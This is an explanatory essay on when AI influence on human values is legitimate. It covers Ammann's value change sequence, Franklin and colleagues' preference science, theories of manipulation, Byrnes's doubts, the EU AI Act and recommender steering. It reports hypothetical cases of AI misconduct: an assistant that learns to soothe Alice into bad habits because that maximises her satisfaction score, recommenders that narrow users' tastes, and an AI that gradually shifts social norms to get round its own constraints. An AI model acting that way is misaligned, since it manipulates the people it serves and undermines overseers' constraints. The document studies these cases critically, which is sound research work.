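# The value change problem: when AI influence on human values is legitimate

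## Why human values are not a fixed target for AI

The value change problem is how artificial intelligence should treat people whose values change over time, given that AI systems can cause some of those changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) introduces it with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and order fast food. The assistant is supposed to do what Alice wants, but her instructions now conflict. Refusing would override her current request, while complying would drop a safeguard she set up for this situation.

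Carroll and colleagues continue the story to show that waiting to see what Alice ends up endorsing does not help. Suppose the developers trained the assistant to maximise her long-term satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health produces more satisfaction than constantly encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her, and she settles into bad eating habits and is truly content. She now approves of how things went, but her earlier self would have been horrified and might have called it manipulation.

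Alignment means making AI systems act in line with what people want, value or intend. A value is something a person cares about that guides their reasoning and choices over time, such as Alice's concern for her health. A preference is a liking or a ranking of options, such as burger over salad tonight, though many writers on alignment use "preference" for both. Common methods collect people's judgements, turn them into a reward function (a rule that scores outcomes), and train the AI to maximise the score. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) identifies two ways these methods assume that nothing will change: developers adopt one set of values or behaviours as a permanent target, and personalised assistants aim at whatever preferences they currently infer. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that satisfied preferences are a poor measure of success, because they look the same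 whether a system respected people's agency or, as in Alice's case, altered what they wanted.

### Two founding works

Franklin, Ashton, Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, called for a new field, Preference Science, to study how AI systems alter what people like. They start from recommender systems, which learn from users' behaviour and then change it. Behaviour in turn shapes preference, since people often come to like what they are used to doing. They deliberately define preference broadly, as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that produces liking or disliking. They also want researchers to study meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have (a person may have a racist instinct and wish it gone), and preference-change preferences, which are about how preferences are formed or altered (a person may object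 to subliminal advertising even for a product they would have liked anyway). Researchers in the field would run experiments that measure preference itself as the outcome, and would have to determine which changes are permissible and which are manipulation.

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, proposed in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a machine's objective should be to maximise the realisation of human preferences. Franklin and colleagues call any such attempt futile unless it acknowledges that AI can change those preferences. A machine can satisfy more preferences either by giving people what they want or by changing what they want, and an objective that counts only satisfied preferences does not distinguish between the two. The disagreement is smaller than the word "futile" suggests. Carroll and colleagues credit Russell's book with the warning that systems optimised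 for users' future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy, and Russell is himself a co-author of the paper about Alice. Franklin and colleagues add the claim that AI cannot be used safely until somebody understands how it changes preferences.

Nora Ammann began publishing *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* in October 2023 on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked sites where alignment researchers post their work. Her argument has three premises: human values are malleable, some changes in values are legitimate and others are not, and AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values change. She concludes that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes nor block legitimate ones. Whether a change is legitimate depends on how it came about, whatever the new values are, and Ammann's test is self-determination. *Value Malleability and its implication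 for AI alignment*, a workshop version of the argument, has the same three premises. Franklin and colleagues mostly call for measuring value change, while Ammann asks what justifies objecting to a change once it has been measured.

### The case for malleability

The rest of the argument depends on the first premise. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, distinguishes three forms of value change. In value replacement, a new value displaces an old one on the same issue. For example, Anna ate meat, then changed her mind about the moral standing of animals and became a vegetarian. In value development, a person gains a new value without losing an old one, as when Bob comes to value compassion while still valuing courage. In value refinement, an existing value becomes more nuanced. Clara used to think honesty meant not knowingly saying false things, but later decided that it also rules out deceiving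 people by other means.

Ammann sets two conditions for any of these to count as genuine change. The change must be substantial enough to show in how the person reasons and behaves, and the person must have been able, "in the relevant sense", to take a different path. Ammann admits that this phrase leaves a lot unexplained, and asks readers to take it in its common-sense meaning. Clara, for example, could have come to care about whether people are honest out of virtue or reluctant duty, or about whether white lies are acceptable. If the way she refined honesty had been inevitable, it would be fairer to say that a fixed value had unfolded. Ammann also excludes what she calls pretend change, such as when a person complies at gunpoint but keeps the same values as before.

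Ammann's first evidence is childhood. If values never changed, children would already have the complete values of the adults they become, which few people believe. A child who loves animals and plans to be a vet may end up caring about music and playing the violin. A defender of fixed values can reply that the adult's values were latent in the child. Ammann answers with the example of a child who finds all violence atrocious. That child could become a pacifist, or an adult who thinks the state's monopoly on force is what keeps violence down. If the outcome is already settled inside the child and only the observer is uncertain, the theory relies on something unobservable that doesn't improve its predictions, since nobody can say in advance which latent value is there. If the outcome depends on what the child lives through, the child's values are malleable, though inborn tendencies can still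 make some outcomes likelier.

If Ammann could keep only one of her arguments, she would keep the one about novelty. Human minds are limited and nobody is born with a complete picture of the world, so people run into situations they have never considered and have not judged good or bad. Her examples are contraception, which changed attitudes to sex, marriage and the role of women, and artificial wombs, which may change attitudes to parenthood. She argues that a limited mind must sometimes form new values to function in such a world.

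Ammann takes her last two cases from recent philosophy. L. A. Paul's transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent or living in an unfamiliar culture, change people's values in ways they cannot fully foresee. Most people go through at least one, and few arrange their lives to avoid them. Agnes Callard's aspiration is more deliberate. A person who sets out to appreciate haute cuisine does not yet enjoy it as a connoisseur does, and acts on what Callard calls an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". In Minds Almost Meeting's *Can We Change Values?*, a podcast conversation with the economist Robin Hanson, Callard contrasts aspiration with checking one value against another. When she asks whether buying more dresses is compatible with having space in her bedroom, she holds some value fixed to judge the rest. Aspiration, she says, means coming to value more fully something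 one already values, while other things fade into the background. As Ammann says, both accounts support the claim that values are malleable only if they are accurate. A sceptic could also object that, as Callard words it, the aspirant already values the thing to some degree before the change begins.

### The objection from fixed terminal values

A sceptic can object that only instrumental values change. Philosophers call a value instrumental if a person holds it for the sake of something else, and terminal if they hold it for its own sake. In Ammann's illustration, somebody who likes chocolates and believes there are some in a yellow box will want the box until they learn that it is empty, but their liking for chocolate won't change. Similarly, Anna became a vegetarian after learning or concluding something about animals, but perhaps all she ever wanted was to avoid harming creatures that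 matter morally. Garry, who worked at poetry until he loved it, may just have discovered another source of pleasure.

The view that people's terminal values stay fixed is a serious one with a long history. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that their profession could explain even addiction and fashion without supposing that anyone's basic tastes had changed. People who follow fashion, for example, want social distinction throughout, and only the clothes that confer it change. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, also gives a reason why terminal values *should* stay fixed. Under this theory, an agent scores outcomes with a utility function and picks the action with the highest expected score. A future self with different values would pursue different outcomes, which usually score worse by the agent's present function, so the agent has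 reason to resist becoming that self. Ammann concedes in a footnote that the theory treats any genuine change of values as undesirable or irrational. A commenter under the fifth post of her sequence builds on this line of thought, arguing that what Ammann calls value change is change in instrumental values, which is harmless and often good. In the commenter's view, people's ideas about how to organise society ought to develop, for instance, but the values that govern how they develop are terminal, and nobody should want to lose those.

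Ammann accepts that some values are deeper in the sense of being harder to shift, such as not wanting to be hungry. She makes two objections to the stricter version of this idea. First, a theorist can always invent a higher value to explain a change in a lower one. Someone wants the yellow box for the chocolate, the chocolate because it is tasty food, and tasty food for the pleasure. No observation could stop this regress, so the theory "explains too much". Second, the values at the top of such a hierarchy have lost their content. Knowing that Garry seeks pleasure does not help predict whether he will like jazz. Appealing to such values also makes conversations about values worse. A friend who can say what she finds marvellous in a poem gives Garry more reason to try poetry than one who recommends it as an effective route to pleasure.

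These replies show that a fixed hierarchy of values is easy to construct and often uninformative, but they do not show that it is false. A few terminal values could be both real and abstract. The replies also do not address the commenter's claim about what people should want, which could be right even if everybody's values drift.

The argument from novelty is also weaker than Ammann presents it. A fixed way of evaluating can apply to new things, much as the rules of multiplication give an answer for two numbers nobody has multiplied before. So a defender of fixed values need not suppose, as Ammann says they must, that a person's picture of the world already contained everything they would ever judge. Someone who has always cared about suffering and about women's freedom could read about artificial wombs, work out their likely effect on both, and form a firm opinion, having gained only information.

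A fixed rule of this kind, however, must give the same verdict on the same facts, whatever order they arrive in. It would fail if the child who hates violence became a pacifist after meeting pacifists at fifteen and war refugees at twenty, but would have become a defender of strong states had the meetings come in the reverse order. Someone who thinks values are fixed could still posit a fixed rule that takes in the person's entire history and returns what they care about. But that is a rule for changing values, and its results could have been different, which is all malleability requires. The two accounts therefore disagree about whether the order of experiences matters, which is an empirical question. Ammann's examples make such path dependence plausible but do not establish it.

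### If the objector is right

The commenter concedes that actual people are not coherent enough to have immutable terminal values, because their values drift, they are confused about what they value, and they do not separate terminal values from instrumental ones well. The commenter therefore accepts much of what Ammann claims about human psychology. The commenter's remaining point is a recommendation to work out which values are terminal and protect those.

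Following the commenter's view would still require a standard for good and bad influence. The commenter treats careers, diets and political loyalties as mostly instrumental, and an AI can shift all of them by deceiving people about what serves their deeper ends. Someone who lies to the chocolate lover about the yellow box wrongs them without changing any terminal value. And if terminal values include values about how other values should change, an assistant that respects them has to tell acceptable changes from unacceptable ones, which is the same problem Ammann raises.

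Terminal values are also hard to find. Carroll and colleagues consider the possibility that each person has one "true reward function" behind their shifting judgements, and see two ways to reach it. Developers could correct people's inconsistent feedback for bias, but this needs an accurate model of the bias. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal both a person's preferences and how rationally they pursue them, so developers also need some normative assumption that the behaviour cannot supply. Alternatively, people could give their feedback in an ideal state, fully informed and calm, but nobody knows how to bring that about. Carroll and colleagues argue that until one of these methods works, the values developers measure will keep changing, or appear to.

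People's moral choices can be unstable even within days. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs, six of which came up twice in every session, and the analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions over up to two weeks. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated pair about 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the trade-offs were harder. Some seemed to weigh fewer factors as they went, while others' changes looked random. Models trained to predict participants' choices had error rates 5 to 16% higher for the least stable participants than for the stable ones. Two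 weeks is far too short to show a change in anyone's fundamental values, and some of the inconsistency is surely fatigue. The choices alone did not show which changes were reconsideration and which were noise. A commenter on Ammann's first post suggests polling people at various ages to settle whether values change, but the same difficulty would arise over decades.

The objector's view would remove the hardest part of the philosophical problem. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton, 2024) describes a partial solution that treats changes of preference as learning: the AI aims at what a person would want if they were better informed and had thought harder. The paper argues that this is inadequate for people whose informed preferences change through drift, deliberate choice or transformation, because their later preferences are no better informed than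 their earlier ones. It raises the same worry about people who adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. If terminal values never change, there is always a fact about which preferences serve them, so the solution covers every case in principle. There would be a correct answer to whether Alice's assistant should order the fast food, although the assistant would still have to work it out from two contradictory requests.

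## Proposed tests for legitimate influence on values

Alice's assistant needs a rule for which influences on her are acceptable, whether they affect her deepest values or only her plans. Ammann rejects one obvious rule, judging an influence by whether the values she ends up with are good, because a change in a person's values also changes the standard that person judges by. The earlier and later Alice would disagree about the assistant that soothed her, so the answer depends on which of them is judging.

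Ammann therefore looks at how the change came about. She takes the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it concerns the procedures of institutions. A government that wins a fair election is legitimate even if it later passes bad laws. Similarly, a legitimate change can leave a person with values that others consider bad.

A commenter on her argument preferred to limit the outcomes. Under this proposal, society could tolerate a very wide range of values while preventing anyone's values from drifting outside it. The reply was that the exact limits are hard to state, and that common sense, which is supposed to supply them, has changed dramatically over the centuries.

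### Three people who come to love jazz

Ammann judges a value change by how far the person determined the process and how far they could slow, stop or redirect it. She illustrates this with three people who all come to love jazz, so that any difference in legitimacy must lie in the process.

Ammann considers aspiration, in Callard's sense, a legitimate form of value change. For example, Daniel falls asleep from boredom at a concert with a friend who loves jazz. He suspects he is missing something valuable, so he spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts. He struggles to concentrate at first, but the music gradually starts to sound different, and he comes to love it as his friend does. Nobody forced him, and he could have given up at any point.

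In Ammann's example, Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and psychoactive drugs to make its members love the music. She may have chosen to attend the first few meetings freely, but the cult's methods exploit her psychology and leave her little control over what follows. Ammann judges the change illegitimate regardless of which values it produced. One commenter calls the example unfortunate because cults are bad at keeping their members, and adds that people take on new values all the time when they move to a new social group. They pretend to hold the values at first, then come to hold them because pretending is harder to keep up. The commenter thinks this is mostly fine, but it means ordinary social life contains a mild version of what happened to Elsa.

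Finley had no opinion of jazz until a recommender system started showing them videos about its joys. A few weeks later they were obsessed. Ammann finds it unclear whether this influence was legitimate. Finley had no inkling beforehand that jazz was worth pursuing, and took in what the system showed them. The company's interest in income probably shaped the recommendations more than any wish to broaden Finley's horizons, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use, which makes it harder to reflect and cut back. Still, this is far less severe than what the cult did to Elsa.

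Finley's lack of an earlier inkling cannot count for much, since plenty of people discovered the music they love because a radio happened to be on. It matters more whether Finley could notice how much they were watching and stop, which somebody could check by seeing what happens when Finley tries.

Childhood is a harder case for the test. Parents and schools shape children's values long before the children can direct the process, and hardly anyone thinks all of this influence is illegitimate. Ammann offers her account only as a starting point and wants to try it on parenting and education next. She also allows that legitimacy may come in degrees.

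### When the change alters the chooser

One commenter describes a series of cases in which self-determination gives no clear answer. If an iron rod through the skull transforms someone's personality, the change is plainly illegitimate, and perhaps so is any other change made by rearranging a brain from outside. But antidepressants do that too, and people have good reason to take them. Perhaps the difference is that patients take them voluntarily, though a patient might do so without knowing that in their unusual case the drug will cause schizophrenia.

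Foreseeing the consequences does not settle whether a change in values is legitimate either. The commenter borrows a thought experiment in which someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that will make him 1% more like a mass murderer. Taking it makes him slightly more willing to take the next one, and a series of free choices could turn him into somebody he would have abhorred. He might foresee this and sign a contract that forbids his later self to continue. But his later self would want the next pill and reject the restriction. The commenter does not know whether imposing it would be legitimate.

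The pills expose a gap in Ammann's test. She requires that a person be able to halt the process "if she so chooses", but the process changes what the person would choose. A cult member who no longer wants to leave meets this requirement if the door is unlocked, because she could walk out if she chose to. Ammann can answer that the cult has damaged Elsa's capacity to choose as well as her wishes. That seems right about Elsa, but Gandhi may still reason at each step as clearly as he ever did.

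Another commenter thinks the test forbids too much. Some good changes might be impossible to interrupt, like crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway risks injury. The commenter would accept a change that fails Ammann's test if the person endorses it now and would still endorse it after learning and thinking much more. Ammann finds this appealing, but she doubts that there is a single answer to what a better-informed version of someone would endorse, and she does not know how anyone could apply the idea in practice. She accepts that her criterion will rule out some beneficial changes, such as pressing a button that magically turned everyone in the world against war, unless the button let each person back out. She would keep the criterion anyway because she thinks abandoning it risks "much worse fates".

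A comparison with surgery weakens the bridge counterexample. Patients cannot stop an operation halfway, and hospitals treat their informed consent beforehand as enough. Ammann could say something similar about a commitment that a person understands and freely makes. This defence does not cover the peace button, because most of the people it would change never agreed to it.

### Asking people how they want to change

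Franklin and colleagues would judge a change partly by whether it fits the person's meta-preferences (which preferences they want to have) and their preference-change preferences (how they want their preferences to change). Finley might enjoy loving jazz but resent having picked it up from a feed designed to keep them watching, while another user with the same feed might not mind. Ammann's test would treat the two alike if both could have stopped watching.

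Many theories identify a person's true interests with what they would want after calm, fully informed reflection. Franklin and colleagues object that this already takes a side on which version of a person to listen to, which is itself a matter of meta-preference (a preference about one's own preferences). Some people feel that emotional moments reveal their real preferences, and emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones. Franklin and colleagues also warn against letting a weak meta-preference automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, a mild wish to be the kind of person who likes opera should not outweigh an intense dislike of it.

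Franklin and colleagues draw on philosophy and behavioural science to consider which methods of influence are acceptable. The philosopher Ben Colburn argues that subliminal influence is wrong because it leaves people unable to understand why they have the resulting preference. His account rules out manipulation and induced addiction but permits learning and deliberate work on one's own character. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, calls an influence manipulative if it does not engage people's capacity for reflective choice. Franklin and colleagues conclude that people have strong reason to prefer methods that are not manipulative, serve their interests and help them towards their own goals. What people have reason to prefer may differ from what they do prefer, and someone who sincerely did not mind subliminal advertising would be a problem for this conclusion.

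An influence can also alter the higher-order preferences used to judge it. A cult could teach Elsa to love jazz, to be glad that she loves it, and to approve of drugs and indoctrination as ways to learn. Judged by her present preferences, the cult has done nothing wrong. Using the preferences she had before joining gives the right answer for Elsa, but it would hold everyone to their old views about how to change, including someone who used to trust every charismatic teacher and has learned better. A compromise would be to let higher-order preferences change only in ways that were acceptable under the preferences held just before, but each of Gandhi's pills meets that requirement. The approach therefore works best for influences that leave higher-order preferences alone. For deeper changes, it needs an independent standard for the process, such as Ammann's.

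### Legitimacy and manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups most definitions under three ideas.

- **Bypassing reason.** In one influential version, manipulation is hidden influence, which people do not notice and could not easily notice. This fits subliminal advertising as people imagine it, but nobody fails to notice nagging or a guilt trip.
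- **Trickery.** The manipulator gets someone to adopt a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or some other faulty state of mind, as Iago does to Othello. Peer pressure can work without any trick.
- **Pressure.** The manipulator makes refusal costly but stops short of coercion. This covers nagging and emotional blackmail, though most philosophers who write about pressure think it is only one kind of manipulation.

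Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers more cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common. Some philosophers, such as Shlomo Cohen, have concluded that no strict definition will work.

Elsa's cult is manipulative on any of these accounts, but Finley's feed is hard to classify. If the videos were accurate and jazz is worth admiring, nobody tricked or pressured Finley. The influence may have been hidden in that Finley never thought about it, but they could easily have worked it out.

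Manipulation also differs from illegitimate value change, since either can occur without the other. A teenager who nags a parent into buying a phone manipulates the parent without changing what the parent values, and an iron rod can change someone's values without anyone manipulating them. Manipulation isn't always wrong overall, either. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. He may well be justified, although it would have been better to find another way. Ammann's peace button raises the same conflict between a good result and an objectionable method.

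Her emphasis on self-determination resembles the common view that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy. The philosopher Sarah Buss disputes that view. She argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that much manipulation is benign or even valuable, as in courtship. Defenders of the common view reply that people who act on false information are less able to achieve the ends they chose. Buss's argument is also about everyday tactics, whereas Elsa's treatment is closer to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls global manipulation, the radical reprogramming of a person's mind. Philosophers typically do think that global manipulation takes away free will.

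Recommender systems are a problem for any account of manipulation that requires intention. An algorithm that tries out different content, notifications and layouts, and keeps whatever raises engagement, could settle on methods that anyone would call manipulative if a human had picked them, although nobody intended or foresaw this. Some philosophers would say that manipulation needs no intention, and others that such systems are merely "manipulation-like". Michael Klenk proposes a middle position, that influence is manipulative when it operates without regard to whether it gives people reasons to act or feel as they do. Ammann's test avoids the dispute, because Finley's ability to stop watching is the same whether or not an engineer meant to create a jazz fan.

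### Byrnes's doubt that there is a principled line

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (11 May 2026), Steven Byrnes, a research fellow at Astera, suspects there may be no principled line between good counsel and manipulation. His argument concerns a hypothetical AI modelled on the brain, not today's language models. He wants a definition that would hold even if a very capable AI had something to gain by getting round it. For example, an AI that wants people to feel as much pleasure as possible, and also wants to respect social norms, could gradually shift those norms until they allowed the future it wanted, even one with everyone on a heroin drip.

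Byrnes traces the ordinary idea of manipulation to a picture of free will as an uncaused cause. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and they press it, people trace the action back to Bob's will, but if he gives honest advice, they trace it to the will of the person who pressed the button. Everyone's wants have earlier causes in biology and circumstance, however, so neither action has an uncaused starting point. The better an AI could predict how a person would respond to each thing it might say, the less use it would have for the idea that the person's choice began with them. Byrnes adds that people choose the word "counsel" or "manipulation" partly by whether they approve of the influence.

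One proposed solution is an AI that supplies relevant information but is indifferent to what people end up wanting. Byrnes thinks this matches ordinary intuitions well, but he rejects it because he expects the most important use of advanced AI to be discovering surprising truths, especially about AI safety, and explaining them to people. An AI that did not care whether its listeners understood would do this badly, because explaining something counterintuitive requires noticing where the listener is confused and working out how to correct them. That means steering the listener towards a belief, and since beliefs and desires are entangled, it steers their desires as well.

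Later in the post, Byrnes asks whether an AI could rely on the same confused idea of free will that humans do and still be helpful, as humans manage to be. He expects an AI that models people well to leave that idea behind, just as an engineer plotting a course to the moon does not use the impression that it follows them at night. He also considers training an AI to copy human judgements about which interactions are good, but the AI might then shift those judgements over time, which is Elsa's problem on the scale of a whole culture. His "current guess" is that no definition useful for this purpose exists.

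The part about free will is the easiest to drop. One commenter points out that deception can be described without it, as A telling H falsehoods that H then acts on in a way that serves A. Byrnes replied that his discussion of intuitions was background, and that his main argument was his review of the definitions people have tried. Falsehoods are also the easy case, since carefully selected truths can steer people too.

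A commenter suggests a different reply to his argument against indifference, which is that the AI could try to make people fully understand the evidence and arguments without trying to influence what they conclude. This answers much of the objection. A philosophy lecturer can work hard to get students to follow an argument for the existence of God without minding whether they end up believing in God. But the lecturer still chooses which arguments to teach.

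Max Harms, an alignment researcher, suggests a stopgap that penalises an AI for moving people's values away from where they would have been without it. He proposes to protect terminal values and leave plans open to influence. His AI could tell someone that a shop was closed, but not tell them intense stories about the suffering of pigs that changed how much they cared about pigs. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated his criticism of the stopgap. However, the proposal could also prevent changes that people would welcome. Anna, the vegetarian in Ammann's example, might have changed her mind after hearing such stories and been glad that she did.

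Another commenter would check whether the outcome depends on the listener. An AI that wants a world full of pink ponies will adapt its arguments to each person so that everyone ends up wanting ponies. Good counsel leads different people to different conclusions, though the commenter admits that it sometimes brings everyone to the same answer. Convergence therefore does not prove manipulation, but investigators could look for it.

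One respondent bases a definition of "legitimate" on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle that people should normally trust the opinions they expect to hold later. There are exceptions, such as when they expect to be drunk or gaslit, and the respondent calls a change illegitimate when this trust fails. Many people refuse heroin although they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they do not regard that change as legitimate. Byrnes agreed that "legitimate" is probably a better term than "not manipulating", but he thinks it names a complex mixture of human wishes and so is not the definition he was looking for.

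Daniel's case still differs from Elsa's. Many useful concepts have clear examples but vague boundaries. Byrnes's argument matters most when a system is searching hard for a way across the boundary between legitimate and illegitimate influence, because it will then find the unclear cases.

### Rules in practice

Legislators and companies have written rules without waiting for a definition. The draft of Article 5 of the EU's AI Act that Franklin and colleagues cite banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques to materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes physical or psychological harm. The version that the EU adopted in 2024 also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and it applies whether the distortion is the objective or the effect. For the ban to apply, the technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them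 to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Another clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

Because the Act includes effects, it partly covers systems that manipulate people without anyone intending it, although the word "purposefully" makes this arguable. But the Act is about harmful decisions, so it clearly doesn't cover Finley's new hobby, and it probably doesn't cover a slow change in what someone cares about that never leads to an identifiable harmful decision.

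Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026 version), which the company uses in training Claude, has no such threshold of harm in its rule on manipulation. It defines manipulation as trying to influence people's beliefs or actions by illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. Claude may use evidence, demonstrations and well-reasoned arguments, and may appeal to emotion or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not use bribery to convince people that something is true, or exploit their psychological weaknesses or biases. This combines two of the philosophers' accounts. The definition is about bypassing reason, while the rule on emotional appeals, like the trickery accounts, depends on whether the emotion fits the facts.

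Anthropic also wants Claude to protect people's ability to reach their own conclusions and to be wary of promoting its own views. Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all in one direction could have an outsized effect on society and make opinions more uniform. Of these rules, this one comes closest to covering the kind of gradual influence that changed Finley.

Claude can still choose what to emphasise. If someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently, Claude might point out that hindsight makes things clearer than they were at the time. But it may not use selective emphasis to create a false impression. In a conversation, Claude has to judge the difference itself, even though its own influence is in question. On the web page for *Claude’s Constitution*, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude might not always live up to the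 document and promises to be open about where it falls short.

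## How AI systems change values or keep them from changing

Franklin and colleagues drew a causal diagram of how preferences change, which helps explain how a feed could have given Finley a love of jazz. It has four parts: preference, behaviour, capability (a person's mental and physical skills) and choice architecture (the surroundings in which people choose). Surroundings shape preference directly, and so does capability, because people tend to prefer activities they find easy. Preference and behaviour influence each other. So do behaviour and capability, since practice builds skill and people avoid what they find hard. Behaviour and surroundings also influence each other, since people alter the places they act in. Surroundings affect capability too, because people learn skills better in some surroundings than in others.

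Suppose a recommender system puts a jazz video at the top of Finley's feed, and Finley clicks on it mainly because it is there. The system records the click and recommends more jazz, so Finley's behaviour changes their surroundings in turn. As Finley keeps listening, they get used to jazz and better at following a solo, which makes them like it more and click on more of it. Franklin and colleagues warn that this loop can escalate out of control, because commercial recommenders are designed to increase clicks, purchases and viewing time. Most infer what users like from their behaviour, since companies found that users' own ratings were worse at predicting behaviour.

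If behaviour feeds back into preference, as in the diagram, designers who change what people do may also change what they prefer. This undermines a common defence of nudging, which is that designers only influence behaviour and leave all options open. However, the evidence for each arrow comes from separate lines of research, and the diagram does not show how strong any of the effects are. A change in preference also need not be a change in values, since it may only be a passing taste.

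### Predicting people and steering them

The first risk Ammann describes is that AI systems will cause illegitimate changes in values. Her main example is a company that can steer the people whose behaviour it predicts. If a user called Finley clicks on jazz half the time and comedy the other half, with no pattern, the platform will get about half its predictions wrong however much data it collects. But if it shows Finley almost nothing except jazz until they stop clicking on comedy, it can predict "jazz" every time and nearly always be right.

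Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, distinguish two ways for a firm to choose an algorithm. In ex-ante optimisation, it picks the one that makes the fewest errors on data it already has. In ex-post optimisation, it also considers how people will respond to the algorithm, for example by trying out several versions on randomly chosen users. They split the error of a new algorithm θ into two parts:

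$$R(\varphi,\theta) + \big[R(\theta,\theta) - R(\varphi,\theta)\big]$$

Here R(φ,θ) is the average error θ makes about people still using the old algorithm φ, and R(θ,θ) is its average error once people have adapted to θ. The bracket, R(θ,θ) − R(φ,θ), is the part due to steering. An algorithm that shows and predicts only jazz has an error of 0.5 on Finley's original tastes. If it changes those tastes completely, the bracket is −0.5 and the total error is zero. Ex-ante optimisation minimises only R(φ,θ), so it would miss this gain.

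Performative power measures how much a firm can change people in this way. For each algorithm f that the firm could deploy, an investigator compares each user's data z(u) with what the data would be under f, and averages the differences over all users. Performative power is the largest average that any available algorithm could produce:

$$P = \sup_{f} \; \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{u \in U} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}(z(u), z_f(u))\big]$$

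For example, suppose a platform has two viewers. Its most influential algorithm would raise one viewer's weekly watching of a genre from two hours to five and cut the other's from four to three. The changes are three hours and one hour, so the platform's performative power over that genre is their average, two hours. Hardt and colleagues prove that performative power limits how much a firm can gain from ex-post optimisation, so a firm with very little of it can do about as well by learning from existing data. In their theoretical model, a monopoly that personalises its decisions has the most power, while two firms offering perfect substitutes can have none.

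Hardt and colleagues designed the measure for competition policy, and their examples are about behaviour, such as how long viewers watch and what kind of videos creators make. The definition does not specify which data to use. *Performative Prediction* (2023) suggests studying how a change in ranking affects the wellbeing of video producers, and an investigator could also use answers to a questionnaire about values. But if the data are watch times, the measure cannot distinguish someone who has come to love jazz from someone who leaves autoplay on. Ammann concedes in a footnote that the change in a population may not be entirely a change in values, but expects a good part of it usually will be.

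Ammann considers this kind of steering illegitimate because people have no meaningful part in how they are changed, and the design of the feed makes it harder for them to change course. She expects personal assistants to have similar effects. An assistant that predicts what its user wants for dinner will be right more often if the user always wants a burger and fries, so it could improve its predictions by narrowing the user's tastes, even if nobody intends this.

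### Side effects and incentives

Micah Carroll, who led the paper about Alice, objected in a comment that recommenders need not make people more predictable. A system might do better by making someone's tastes erratic but easy to satisfy. Most recommenders also optimize only one step ahead, choosing whatever the user is most likely to engage with now. Clickbait works well by that standard and may leave the user less predictable later.

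Carroll also distinguishes side effects from influence that a system's objective rewards. Ammann had cited studies in which recommenders favoured popular items and their recommendations became more uniform. Carroll regards this as a side effect, like television's effect on how people produced and consumed information. Carroll is more concerned about a system that plans ahead to maximise engagement over a long period, because it can score better by first changing the user.

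Ammann agreed that current recommenders are short-sighted, but replied that the pressure towards predictability comes partly from the economy in which firms use them. Whether an influence is a side effect depends on what counts as the optimiser. A company could test a hundred recommenders that each optimise only for the next click, and keep the one that earns the most over a year. If that one earns more because it makes its users compulsive, the company as a whole has optimised for the influence ex post, even though none of the recommenders did. Ammann also worries that AI could run so much of a future economy that incentives of this kind operate without belonging to any single system.

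Her reply explains how short-sighted recommenders could still end up changing people for profit. It supports her claim about predictability less well, because companies keep what makes money, and a user who falls for a new kind of clickbait every day could be more profitable than one with settled habits.

### Value collapse

Ammann's second risk is that AI will prevent legitimate changes in values. She adapts the idea of value collapse from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. People's values guide their attention, so someone who values curiosity is more likely to notice it in others. When people express a value as a metric, they define more sharply what deserves attention. If a school judges education by grade averages, its teachers and students attend more to what grades capture and less to wisdom, intellectual curiosity and a sense of civic duty. People usually improve a crude statement of what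 they care about by noticing what it leaves out. But they are unlikely to notice what they no longer look for, so the metric goes uncorrected and comes to dominate their reasoning.

Ammann does not want to abolish metrics. Grades let a school compare performance in subjects as different as maths and sport, but only because they leave out so much detail. She is concerned that people lose sight of what metrics leave out.

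Ammann thinks AI will make value collapse worse. Her example is a firm that uses AI to screen job applications. A human reader might realise from an unusual application that the firm should look for different qualities, or even hire for a different role. An AI that optimises for the firm's existing criteria is better than a person at finding candidates who meet them and at ignoring everyone else. The firm therefore has fewer chances to discover what is wrong with its criteria, and fewer still as the AI takes over more of the decision. Similarly, George might ask an AI assistant to suggest a new hobby and receive only suggestions that fit his existing interests.

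The firm could avoid this outcome, for instance by having someone read a random sample of the rejected applications. Ammann accepts that people may find ways to state their values explicitly and still catch their mistakes, and that technology could help people develop their values. She claims only that collapse tends to happen when nobody takes care to prevent it. Her evidence is a set of familiar cases, such as step counts replacing a richer idea of health. She cites no measurements of what people valued before and after a metric was introduced.

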